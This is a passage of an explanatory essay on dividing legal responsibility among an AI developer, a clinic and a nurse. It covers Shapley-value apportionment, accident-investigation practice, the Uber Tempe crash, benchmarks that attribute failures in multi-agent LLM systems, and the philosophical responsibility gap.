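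[s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here s is the number of parties in S, and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is the harm that i adds by joining them. The developer adds $900,000 of harm whether it joins the clinic alone, the nurse alone, or both. These groups have weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which add up to 2/3.

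In the variant, the harm occurs only when the last lapse is in place. Each party comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets a share of 1/3, or $300,000. This table compares the measures in both cases.

| Case and measure | Developer | Clinic | Nurse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: but-for test | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Original: degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Original: Shapley value | 2/3 ($600,000) | 1/6 ($150,000) | 1/6 ($150,000) | 1 ($900,000) |
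| Variant: but-for test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Variant: degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Variant: Shapley value | 1/3 ($300,000) | 1/3 ($300,000) | 1/3 ($300,000) | 1 ($900,000) |

Ferey and Dehez discuss a case with the same structure as the original. Three firms pour chemicals into a pond, where 75 units are enough to kill the salmon. One firm pours in 50 units and the other two 30 each. Killing the salmon took the first firm's pollution plus that of either other firm, so the Shapley shares are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The but-for test would make the first firm pay for everything, which Ferey and Dehez think "could hardly be considered fair".

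### Why this formula?

Many formulas produce shares that add up to 1. The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only one with four properties that Ferey and Dehez consider attractive in law:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole loss.
- **Null player:** a party whose lapse never adds any harm, whatever the others do, pays nothing.
- **Symmetry:** two parties who always add the same harm pay the same.
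- **Additivity:** if a case consists of two separate harms, each party pays the same in total whether the court divides them together or one at a time.

Additivity is the least obvious of these properties. Suppose three companies pollute a lake that contains two fish farms. The first and second companies ruin one farm, and the second and third ruin the other. Without additivity, the total a company owes might depend on whether the farms sued together or separately. Courts already separate divisible harms before they apportion fault, so additivity fits their practice.

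Symmetry is harder to accept. It makes the clinic and the nurse pay $150,000 each, even if the clinic was much more at fault. The formula also treats necessity and sufficiency alike, though Sartorio thought nobody could compare them. In another of Ferey and Dehez's cases, a bridge collapses if it carries six or more units on top of a train's weight. One person leaves six units on it and two others leave three each. The first person's load was enough by itself but wasn't necessary, because the other two loads together were also enough. The formula gives that person 2/3, the same share as the developer, whose error was necessary but not enough by itself. Somebody who thinks necessity matters more has no reason to accept both results.

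### Adding fault to the formula

Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, drop symmetry, which would require dividing each shared part of the damage equally, so that the formula can reflect fault. Their weighted Shapley value uses percentages of responsibility as the weights. They argue that this version matches the Restatement's two steps, which separate the damage by cause and then divide each shared part by those percentages.

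Their main example is an English case, *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001). Mrs Webb, whose leg was vulnerable after childhood polio, tripped on her employer's badly maintained forecourt. Doctors then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled her whole claim for £165,953 and sought contribution from the hospital trust. The Court of Appeal attributed £53,945 to the fall alone and £112,008 to the amputation. The bank bore the first sum because the doctors had nothing to do with the fall. Because the fall and the negligent advice had both contributed to the amputation, the court held the bank 25 percent responsible for it and the trust 75 percent.

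| | Bank | Hospital trust |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from the fall | £53,945 | £0 |
| Harm from the amputation | £28,002 | £84,006 |
| Total with the court's weights | £81,947 | £84,006 |
| Total with equal weights | £109,949 | £56,004 |

The formula describes the court's reasoning accurately, but the 25 and 75 percent came from the judges. In the variant of the dosing example, the formula adds even less to the result. All three lapses were necessary for the whole injury, so there is only one part to divide. If jurors assign the developer, the clinic and the nurse 30, 50 and 20 percent of the fault, the weighted Shapley value returns those same percentages.

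In the original example, the standard weighted formula with the same weights charges the developer $607,500, the clinic $112,500 and the nurse $180,000. The clinic would pay less than the nurse despite being two and a half times as much at fault. The formula gives more weight to orders in which the parties most at fault come late. When all the lapses are necessary, the last party completes the harm. Here, a clinic that comes after both the developer and the nurse adds nothing, because the harm is already complete. Ferey and Dehez apply their weights to harms that build up in sequence, as in *Webb*, and to harms that needed every lapse, but do not recommend them for overdetermined cases. This example shows why a court should not extend them to such cases without a different way of using the weights.

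Their test of fairness also works poorly when harm is overdetermined. They call a division "unobjectionable" if every group of parties pays at least the harm it would have caused alone and no more than the extra harm its participation caused. These conditions work well in *Webb*, where they require the bank to pay for the fall. In the original dosing example, however, neither the clinic's nor the nurse's participation caused extra harm, so the only unobjectionable division makes the developer pay all $900,000. Ferey and Dehez call this kind of result unfair in the pond case. In the two-fires case, no division passes, because each person would have to pay at least the whole loss and at most nothing. For these cases, the Shapley value needs a different defence from the one that supports it in *Webb*.

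### Agents that act with some randomness

So far, every lapse either leads to the harm or doesn't. But AI agents often choose actions probabilistically, and the results can be uncertain too. Mu and Najib (2026) extend the Shapley value to such systems in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. They model the agents as players in a game with a set of possible states. At each step, the agents choose their actions simultaneously, and the combination of actions determines the probability of each next state.

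Mu and Najib give the example of two self-driving cars that approach a junction in the snow and will crash unless at least one stops. Braking would give the first car an 80 percent chance of stopping and the second a 40 percent chance, but neither brakes. To measure a group's contribution, Mu and Najib keep its members' conduct fixed and assume that everyone else would have done whatever made the crash least likely, which here means braking.

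| Which cars fail to brake | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 12 percent |
| First car only | 60 percent |
| Second car only | 20 percent |
| Both | 100 percent |

The first car's failure to brake adds 48 percentage points to the risk if the second car brakes and 80 if it doesn't. The average is 64 points, so its degree of responsibility is 0.64. The second car's failure adds 8 points if the first car brakes and 40 if it doesn't, so its degree is 0.24. The two degrees add up to 0.88, the risk the cars could have avoided by braking. Neither car is responsible for the other 0.12, because the crash might have happened even if both had braked.

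The cars behaved identically, but the formula assigns more responsibility to the first because it was better able to stop. That seems reasonable if the difference came from the road. If the second car was less able to stop because its owner had neglected the tyres, the neglect would lower the car's responsibility unless the model also treated the state of the tyres as a choice.

Mu and Najib prove that the degrees of responsibility always add up to the avoidable risk, that agents who contribute equally receive equal degrees, and that an agent with no effect receives 0. Their further claim, that an agent's degree can't fall when the outcome is made broader but remains avoidable, is not true in general. Suppose the brakes always work and neither car uses them. Each car then has a degree of 1/2 for the crash. A broader outcome is that the first car enters the junction without stopping, which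 happens in every such crash and in some near misses. The second car has no responsibility for that outcome, so its degree falls from 1/2 to 0.

The calculation goes through every possible group of agents. With three agents there are eight groups, including the empty one, and with twenty there are more than a million. Mu and Najib show that the calculation needs only polynomial space, so the memory required grows at a manageable rate with the size of the model, but it may still take a long time. It is easy for three parties to a lawsuit, but a system with hundreds of interacting agents would probably require approximations.

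Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a simpler formula for firms that build and deploy AI agents. A party's causal contribution is the probability of the harm given what happened, minus the probability of the harm if that party's relevant decisions had been removed. Parties are responsible in proportion to their contributions, but only if they could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions, such as regulators or certification bodies, that could have closed the gap but did not. Hu and colleagues accept that nobody can observe these contributions directly, and suggest estimating them from records of what each component did and from reruns with one component changed.

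This contribution is a but-for test with probabilities. In the original dosing example, it is 1 for the developer and 0 for the clinic and the nurse. Hu and colleagues' rule against evasion requires that everyone whose contribution was positive and foreseeable receive some responsibility. The rule doesn't cover the clinic, whose contribution is 0 only because the nurse was also careless. A firm could therefore escape responsibility by pointing to somebody else's failure, which the rule was supposed to prevent.

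### How the answers depend on the inputs

The Shapley value depends on who counts as a party. Suppose that in the variant the clinic had hired a contractor to check every morning that the alarm was on, and the contractor never did. The injury would then have required four lapses: the model's error, the clinic's decision to switch off the alarm, the contractor's failure to switch it back on, and the nurse's inattention. Each party's share would be 1/4. The developer and the nurse would each owe $225,000 instead of the $300,000 they owed with a 1/3 share, though neither the model nor the developer's conduct has changed. The clinic and its contractor would together owe $450,000, whereas a clinic that did both jobs itself would owe $300,000.

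Splitting a party can also have the opposite effect. In the original example, suppose the alarm worked only if the clinic left it on and a contractor maintained it, and both failed. The developer's share then rises from 2/3 to 3/4, and the other three parties have 1/12 each. A court could treat the clinic and its contractor as one party and divide their joint share afterwards, but it would need a reason for grouping those two firms and not others. In a long AI supply chain, where one company may do work that three companies do elsewhere, that choice could greatly change how much each party owes.

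What counts as proper conduct matters even more, because the formula compares each lapse with what the party should have done. The original example assumes that the developer should have sold a model that converts units correctly and that the nurse should have read each dose and responded to alarms. Suppose instead that the nurse should also have checked each dose in a reference book, which would have revealed the error without an alarm. Then only the model's error and the nurse's lapse matter, because the alarm couldn't have helped a nurse who ignored it and a careful nurse wouldn't have needed it. Or suppose the developer only had to warn clinics about conversion errors, and this clinic would have ignored the warning. Then the failure to warn made no difference, so the developer pays nothing.

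| Standard of proper conduct | Developer | Clinic | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original example | $600,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Nurse should also have used a reference book | $450,000 | $0 | $450,000 |
| Developer only had to give a warning | $0 | $450,000 | $450,000 |

The physical events are the same in every row. Lawyers would have to settle what each party owed the patient before anyone could use the formula, and that is often what the parties are arguing about. Mu and Najib assume that everyone else would have done their best to prevent the harm. This does not avoid the problem, because it replaces the law's standard of reasonable care with a much stricter one, under which the nurse would presumably have used the reference book.

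A different weakness of the degree of responsibility is that it can change when someone adds detail to the causal model. Chockler and Halpern return to Suzy and Billy, but this time Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's gets there. A model that includes only the throws and the breaking gives each child 1/2. If the model also has variables for whose rock hits the bottle, Billy's throw is no longer a cause and scores 0. Suzy scores 1, or 1/2 if the modeller rules out the possibility that Billy's accurate throw would have missed.

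The same thing can happen to the nurse. We can add a variable to the original dosing model for whether the nurse ignores a warning. Its value is 0, since the silent alarm gave no warning to ignore. The larger model predicts the same result as the original for every combination of alarm and attention. But the nurse's score falls from 1/2 to 0, because inattention could have led to the injury only through an ignored warning. The clinic's score rises to 1, or stays at 1/2 under the same kind of restriction as Suzy's. If the extra variable is instead whether an attentive nurse is left without a warning, the clinic scores 0 and the nurse gets the higher score. These are Wright's two opposite verdicts on the braking case. Each follows from a defensible model, and we can't use the definition to choose between them.

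The Shapley value is the same in all three models because it depends only on what would have happened under each combination of lapses. This is also a drawback, because it means Billy owes $50 for a bottle that his rock never touched.

### The defenders' reply

Halpern considers it an advantage that the answer depends on the model. He thinks this moves disputes about causation to "the right arena", where people can debate which model better represents the world. He accepts that the mathematics cannot determine which model is right, but thinks it helps people describe exactly where they differ. Ferey and Dehez make a similar point about the properties behind the Shapley value. Accepting the rule means accepting those properties, so anyone who dislikes the result can say which one to reject. Hu and colleagues likewise want the weights given to different kinds of responsibility to be recorded.

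This is an advantage over a jury's unexplained percentage. If an expert testified that the nurse should pay $150,000, the developer's lawyer could see that the figure depends on the assumption that no reasonable nurse would have found the error without an alarm. Other nurses could testify about whether that is true, and if it isn't, the nurse's share might be $450,000. If a jury assigned the nurse 17 percent, the lawyer would have no such assumption to challenge.

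The reply works less well for choices that testimony can't settle, such as whether every order of adding the lapses deserves equal weight, or whether a clinic and its contractor should count as two parties. A formula makes those choices easier to see, but a court that adopts it still has to defend them as fair.

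## How accident investigators attribute causes

Before a court can use any of these formulas, somebody has to find out what each party did and whether acting differently would have changed the outcome. Safety investigators do this work after plane crashes and other disasters. They name causes and recommend changes but do not say how much each cause contributed.

### Why investigators don't assign shares

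Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, contains the rules for investigating aircraft accidents. According to *Annex 13* (2024), published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* quotes the next sentence: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." Any proceedings about blame must be separate from the investigation, according to ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015).

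In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation, marine, road, railway and pipeline accidents. Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of the Board's report on an accident in a lawsuit for damages over that accident.

*Federal Accident Investigations* (Rosa, 2018) traces this rule to the early years of flying. In 1926 Congress told the Department of Commerce to investigate air crashes. The department published a few reports that named the airlines, but stopped when the industry objected. Officials could not compel witnesses to testify, and argued that pilots would not talk if their evidence became public. They also worried that lawsuits might put airlines and aircraft makers out of business. Then a 1931 crash killed Knute Rockne, a famous American football coach, and investigators had to retract a series of conflicting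 explanations. In 1934 Congress settled on a compromise. The department had to publish the probable cause of every fatal air crash and could now subpoena witnesses, but nobody could use its reports in court.

The concern about witnesses is still a good reason for the separation, since even a witness under subpoena can be unhelpful. Protecting a young industry from lawsuits is a much weaker reason today. Investigators also have a simpler reason not to assign shares of responsibility. They have no damages to divide, and recommending one remedy does not make another less useful.

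The separation is not complete, because courts since the 1960s have generally admitted the investigators' factual reports while excluding the Board's conclusions about cause. Rosa notes that the NTSB has begun to put both in one document, and that judges have excluded the combined versions. In a case about a plane crash in Mississippi, the plaintiffs offered to repeat the Board's findings without naming the Board. The judge refused, because passive voice "may obscure who made the determination" but would not change its source. Lawyers therefore need experts who have done their own analysis.

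### Event chains and root causes

The simplest way to explain an accident is as a chain of events, each leading to the next. One of Leveson's teaching slides shows a ferry that capsizes after somebody oversleeps, a deckhand leaves the doors open, the bosun doesn't check them and the captain hurries to leave. For the dosing example, the chain might be:

1. The developer sells a model that it knows makes conversion errors.
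2. The clinic switches off the alarm.
3. The nurse starts approving doses without reading them.
4. The model makes a conversion error.
5. The nurse approves the dose.
6. The patient suffers the injury.

Breaking any one link would have prevented the injury in the variant but not in the original example, even though drawing the events as a chain makes it seem so. In the original example, an investigator who relied on the chain might tell the clinic only to turn the alarm back on, which would leave the next patient no safer. Engineers can avoid this mistake with a fault tree, a diagram that joins events with AND and OR, much like the formula for the original example.

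Root-cause analysis works backwards from the harm. The investigator asks why each event happened until the answer seems fundamental enough to fix, but the facts do not determine where to stop. An investigator who stops at the nurse's approval of the wrong dose will recommend retraining the nurse. One who asks why the dose was wrong will reach the model, and one who asks why nobody noticed the nurse's habit will reach the clinic's managers.

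MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* calls the search for a single root cause "root cause seduction". This search gives investigators an illusion of control and tends to end at an operator's mistake or a broken part. The organisation fixes that symptom and later has much the same accident.

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Nancy Leveson (2026) also objects to failure chains because an accident can happen without anything breaking. Software rarely fails the way a valve does. More often, it does exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe.

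### Probable causes and contributing factors

The NTSB sorts causes into a "probable cause" and "contributing factors". Its staff piece together the sequence of events and draft a report that includes a probable cause, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. The Board's members then decide the final wording.

Members of the US National Transportation Safety Board do not always accept the probable cause their staff draft. In 2019 an airliner ran into trouble landing at Unalaska, Alaska, when one tyre blew out and only one of its four wheels had working brakes. The staff's draft cited crossed brake wiring and the Federal Aviation Administration's decision to approve the plane for an airport with a short safety area. One member successfully proposed adding the pilots' decision to land in a strong tailwind as a contributing factor, AviationPros reported. The members had the same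 evidence as the staff but wanted to give more emphasis to the crew. The categories "probable cause" and "contributing factor" therefore rank causes to some extent, though neither stands for a percentage.

### CAST

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) that does not use this ranking. It treats safety as a control problem. Somebody or something controls each hazardous process and decides what to do based on a model of the process, which may be wrong or out of date. When an accident happens, these controls have failed to keep the process within safe limits, and the analyst tries to find out why.

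The analyst first identifies the hazard and the limit that should have prevented it. The analyst then works outwards from the physical process to whoever controlled it directly, such as a pilot, and to the companies and regulators that influenced the pilot. For each person or organization, the analyst records their safety responsibilities, their unsafe actions, their mistaken beliefs, and the circumstances in which those actions and beliefs made sense.

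MIT OpenCourseWare's main example is Comair Flight 5191, which crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 after taking off from the wrong runway, which was too short for the plane. The aircraft worked properly. An event-chain analysis might stop at the pilots, who did not check their compass heading against the runway and chatted when they should have been concentrating. The CAST analysis, by Comair pilot Paul Nelson, looks well beyond them. Construction had changed the taxi route, but the pilots' chart did not show it. The airport had faxed a notice to Comair, which did not include it in the flight's paperwork. A tired air traffic controller was doing two jobs alone and did not notice where the plane was. Managers had treated the limit on overtime as a budget matter, not a safety one.

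A CAST analysis of the dosing example might begin like this. The entries about what people believed are possibilities to check, because the example doesn't include that information.

| | Responsibility | Unsafe action | Possible mistaken belief | Circumstances to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Approve only safe doses | Approved every dose unread | The alarm would catch a dangerous dose | How many doses the nurse had to approve, and whether anyone had mentioned that the alarm was off |
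| Clinic | Make sure somebody checks the model's doses | Switched off the alarm | The nurse was reading every dose | How often the alarm had sounded for safe doses |
| Developer | Supply a model that converts units correctly | Sold a model with a known fault | Clinics would catch the errors | Whether clinics reported errors, and whether anyone read the reports |

The event chain omits beliefs, so it cannot show that the nurse and the clinic may each have been relying on the other. It also treats the alarm and the nurse as separate links, although this clinic's alarm was useless unless the nurse responded to it. An analyst who notices this dependence can recommend that the software block dangerous doses, which is a better remedy than only sounding an alarm. If the clinic had switched off the alarm because an inspector never asked about it, the analyst would add the inspector to the table too.

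A CAST analysis has no obvious end, because someone always influenced the last person on the list. It also doesn't show which of its many findings mattered most. The analyst starts by assuming that people did what seemed reasonable to them. This helps uncover reasons that an investigator looking for a culprit would miss, but it makes the method unsuitable for judging fault, because some people are reckless. MIT OpenCourseWare accepts this limit and leaves blame to the courts.

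### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system, which was in control. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat, supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds from the car's data and a camera that faced Vasquez.

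| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
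| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and starts a one-second delay before any emergency braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Delay continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel |

Whenever the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Uber had deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it wanted the operator to deal with real emergencies. But the system gave no alert when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, the hardest braking that Uber allowed could not have prevented the crash. In that situation Uber's design called for a gradual slowdown,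 although braking hard would have reduced the force of the impact. The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour when Vasquez turned the wheel.

Vasquez had put a phone at the bottom of the centre console before setting off. Records from video-streaming companies show that Vasquez's account streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the console, and looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Vasquez told investigators that the glances were at the tablet used to log problems, but the tablet's data showed no such activity. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to avoid the crash.

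The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber's system disabled it while it was driving the car, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, the factory braking avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, restaged the crash with a dummy and found that the factory braking either avoided the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed.

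Uber had also removed a human safeguard about five months before the crash, when it stopped putting a second employee in each test car and gave both jobs to one person. This allowed it to run more cars. Uber rarely checked the recordings from cameras that could have revealed phone use, and it had no safety division. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test such cars with an operator inside.

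On this evidence, the crash resembles the variant of the dosing example. The automated system made an error, and either an attentive operator or the factory braking would probably have prevented Herzberg's death. Each of the three failures was therefore probably a but-for cause.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed three contributing factors at Uber: inadequate assessment of risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop paying attention to machines that usually work. It attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg, who had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona's transportation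 department did not oversee testing adequately.

### Was the operator the probable cause?

In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green agrees with almost all of the NTSB's analysis but is astonished by its conclusion. The Board itself described research showing that people are very bad at monitoring reliable automation. Vasquez had completed the same route more than 70 times. Uber had plenty of time and money to prepare for the resulting inattention, but it removed the second employee instead. Green thinks the Board followed an old convention in transport safety, under which the probable cause is whatever came just before the accident and anything earlier merely contributed. That convention usually singles out a pilot, a driver or a nurse. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for an automated system a "moral crumple zone".

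Evans makes a similar complaint about aviation in *NTSB Probable Causes and Bad Apples (and the Bad Apple Index)*, arguing that the NTSB's contributing factors often explain an accident better than its probable cause does.

Serious arguments support the Board's wording. Everyone expected an experimental system to make mistakes, and watching for them was Vasquez's main job. Streaming a show for the whole trip is also different from letting one's mind wander on a familiar road. Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, pointed out in a separate statement that Vasquez knew Uber prohibited phone use. The Board also faulted Uber, and most of its report concerns Uber's management and the regulators. Of its six recommendations, two went to the federal road safety agency, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle officials and one to Uber.

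These points show that Vasquez's conduct was careless and was a cause of the crash. They don't explain why it should rank above the disabled braking, which the probable cause statement doesn't mention. If the reason is that Vasquez had the last opportunity to act, the Board's wording resembles the last-clear-chance rule that courts gave up when they adopted comparative fault. Green prefers to ask who had the best opportunity to prevent the crash, and concludes that Herzberg was probably the main cause because she could have waited for the car to pass. But anyone applying this test must still decide how to weigh the few seconds a pedestrian had to act against the months a company had to plan.

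Uber's later changes support the critics, because replacing Vasquez would have achieved none of them. Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo so that the factory braking could stay on. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away. In Uber's own simulation, its revised software started braking more than four seconds before impact and avoided Herzberg.

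The statute keeps the Board's statement from juries only in civil suits for damages, and newspapers could still print it. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with a crime. Green thinks the charge was wrong because some normal drivers would also have failed to avoid the crash.

### Tracing failures among AI agents

The NTSB could see how Uber's software had classified Herzberg at each moment. Investigators of newer AI systems may instead have to read a long conversation between language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions. Companies now combine several of these agents. One might plan a task, another search a database and a third interpret the results. When the final answer is wrong, investigators have to find the message where the error began.

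Researchers have tried to automate this kind of attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human experts labelled each log with the agent responsible, the step at which it made the decisive mistake, and the reason. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) notes that 58 of the benchmark's 184 logs come from a single hand-built system.

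*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines agent accuracy as the proportion of logs in which a method picks the right agent, and step accuracy as the proportion in which it picks the right step. If an agent acts at steps 2, 5 and 9 and makes its mistake at step 5, a method that picks step 9 has found the right agent but the wrong step. The best results in the original Who&When study were 53.5 percent for the agent and 14.2 percent for the step, which is too inaccurate for a court to rely on.

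Those results came from general-purpose models that read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly halved the part they were searching. Researchers have since built specialised tools, so the 2025 scores don't fairly reflect what is possible now. AgenTracer is a small model trained on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled mistakes, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). CHIEF turns the log into a graph of causes. New methods were still appearing in November 2026, including *CoLFA* (2026) and *RecordRoute* (2026).

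By convention, the benchmark's labels identify the earliest mistake that led to the failure, and even perfect accuracy would mean only that a method agreed with those labels. Suppose three software agents ran the dosing clinic, one recommending doses, one approving them and one raising alarms. The earliest mistake in the log would be the wrong conversion, so a method could score perfectly by identifying only the recommending agent, even though neither of the other two was doing its job. The NTSB's wording in the Tempe case had the opposite bias, towards the last person who could have acted.

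Experts can also disagree about the right label, so *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 289 cases that experts labelled from several perspectives. These labels are more realistic, but they don't provide the single correct answer that would make an attribution tool attractive to a court.

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose combining this kind of tracing with the Shapley value to train agents, not to decide lawsuits. When a group of agents succeeds, they would use the Shapley value to share the credit. When it fails, they would find the first error and penalise harmful steps, but reward later attempts to repair the damage. They have not tested the scheme, but unlike a search for the first error alone, it accounts for how well or badly an agent responds to a mistake somebody else has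 already made.

### Who holds the evidence

All of these methods need records, which the parties under investigation usually hold. In Tempe, Uber had the data from the automated system, the tablet and the cameras. Volvo's equipment recorded only 8 to 15 seconds around the impact, but that was enough for investigators to check that Uber's figures for the car's movements were consistent with it. The Tempe police got the most damaging evidence against Vasquez from the streaming companies' records.

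An investigator of the dosing injury would need records from at least two firms.

| Record | Likely holder | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| The model's version, input and output for this dose | Developer or clinic, depending on whose computers ran the model | Whether the model made the error |
| Test results and earlier complaints | Developer | What the developer knew |
| History of changes to the alarm settings | Clinic | Who switched the alarm off, when and why |
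| Time each dose spent on the approval screen | Clinic or its software supplier | Whether the nurse could have read it |
| Alarms and responses before the alarm was switched off | Clinic | Whether the nurse would have responded |

The last record matters because both the but-for test and the Shapley value depend on what the nurse would have done if the alarm had been on, which investigators cannot determine from a log of the injury.

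A transcript of a group of AI agents shows what they wrote but not what would have happened if one of them had behaved differently. Yang and colleagues propose estimating this by replaying a run up to one agent's first turn, replacing that agent, and letting the others continue with the same random settings. An investigator using this method would need the original models, tools and settings as well as the transcript. A developer that had updated or withdrawn its model might be unable to provide the original version.

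The NTSB can demand evidence, and it gains access to companies' expertise by letting them take part in its investigations as "parties". An injured patient has to request records through a lawsuit and may not know they exist. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* had this problem with Tesla's crash data.

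## Whether an AI system can carry part of the fault

So far, the model's conversion error has always counted against the developer. A juror might object that nobody at the software company chose the wrong dose. The model produced it, and the developer may have been unable to predict which doses it would get wrong. It could then seem natural to give the model its own share of the fault, alongside the clinic's and the nurse's.

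### Causing, being at fault and paying

That suggestion treats three claims as one: that an AI system can cause a harm, that it can be at fault, and that it can pay. Any of these can be true without the others. A storm can cause damage without being at fault, a driver with no money can be at fault but unable to pay, and an insurer pays for accidents it had no part in.

Courts have no difficulty with AI as a cause, because a but-for cause can be a storm, a door latch or a model's error.

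Fault is different because it means falling short of a legal duty, and only a legal person, such as a human being or a company, can owe one. Under American law, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) summarise it, an AI system cannot be a defendant, bear legally relevant fault or compensate a victim, so courts have to trace responsibility to a person or a company. A company isn't human either, but it has money, and its managers can change what it does after it loses a lawsuit. A dosing model would have no money to pay a judgment, and the judgment would give nobody a reason to correct the unit conversion. A legislature could attach an insurance fund to each AI system, but some firm or customer would have to pay into the fund.

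Somebody else must therefore take any share of the fault that jurors would like to give the AI, and Nguyen and colleagues describe two ways to justify giving it to a company. The first treats the AI like an employee. Under American law, an employer who is liable for an employee's carelessness takes on the employee's entire share of the fault. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury assigned 19 percent to an employee and 45 percent to the employer. The court added the two, which put the employer above the state's 60 percent threshold for joint and several liability. The second treats the AI like a product, whose maker may be strictly liable for its defects.

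These analogies can point to different companies. In the dosing example, the clinic put the model to work, as an employer would, but the developer made it. In the variant where either safeguard would have stopped the dose, suppose jurors want to assign 20 percent of the fault each to the model, the developer and the nurse, and 40 percent to the clinic.

| Who takes the model's 20 percent | Developer | Clinic | Nurse |
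|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, as the maker of a product | $360,000 | $360,000 | $180,000 |
| The clinic, as an employer | $180,000 | $540,000 | $180,000 |
| Everyone, in proportion to their own fault | $225,000 | $450,000 | $225,000 |

If nobody took the model's share and each party owed only its own, the patient would lose $180,000.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think it can be unjust to make anybody take the AI's share. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the best-known argument for this view. It runs roughly as follows:

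1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The operator can predict what the machine will do if it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it operates, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it does in a particular situation.
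4. It is therefore unjust to hold either of them responsible for what it does.

Matthias adds that society is unlikely to give up such machines, so the gap will widen as people use more of them.

Normally, someone who burns down a house while using a candle in the ordinary way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. Matthias contrasts this with a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building. The lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, at great expense. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The mistake was also not necessarily a sign of bad workmanship, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

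The main reply is that the manufacturer still controlled the decision to sell a machine that would behave unpredictably. Matthias accepts in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he calls this "a different point" and suggests that there may have been no safer system to sell. For a court, it is often the main point, because liability for negligence generally depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that happened, not the exact accident. Somebody who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but is still responsible for the bite.

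This reply works for the dosing example because the developer knew that the model made conversion errors. It would also work if the model had been the kind of learning machine Matthias had in mind. Such a model might treat every approved dose as correct and learn the error from doses the nurse approved without reading. Nobody would have programmed the error, but the developer would have chosen to let the model learn from unchecked approvals.

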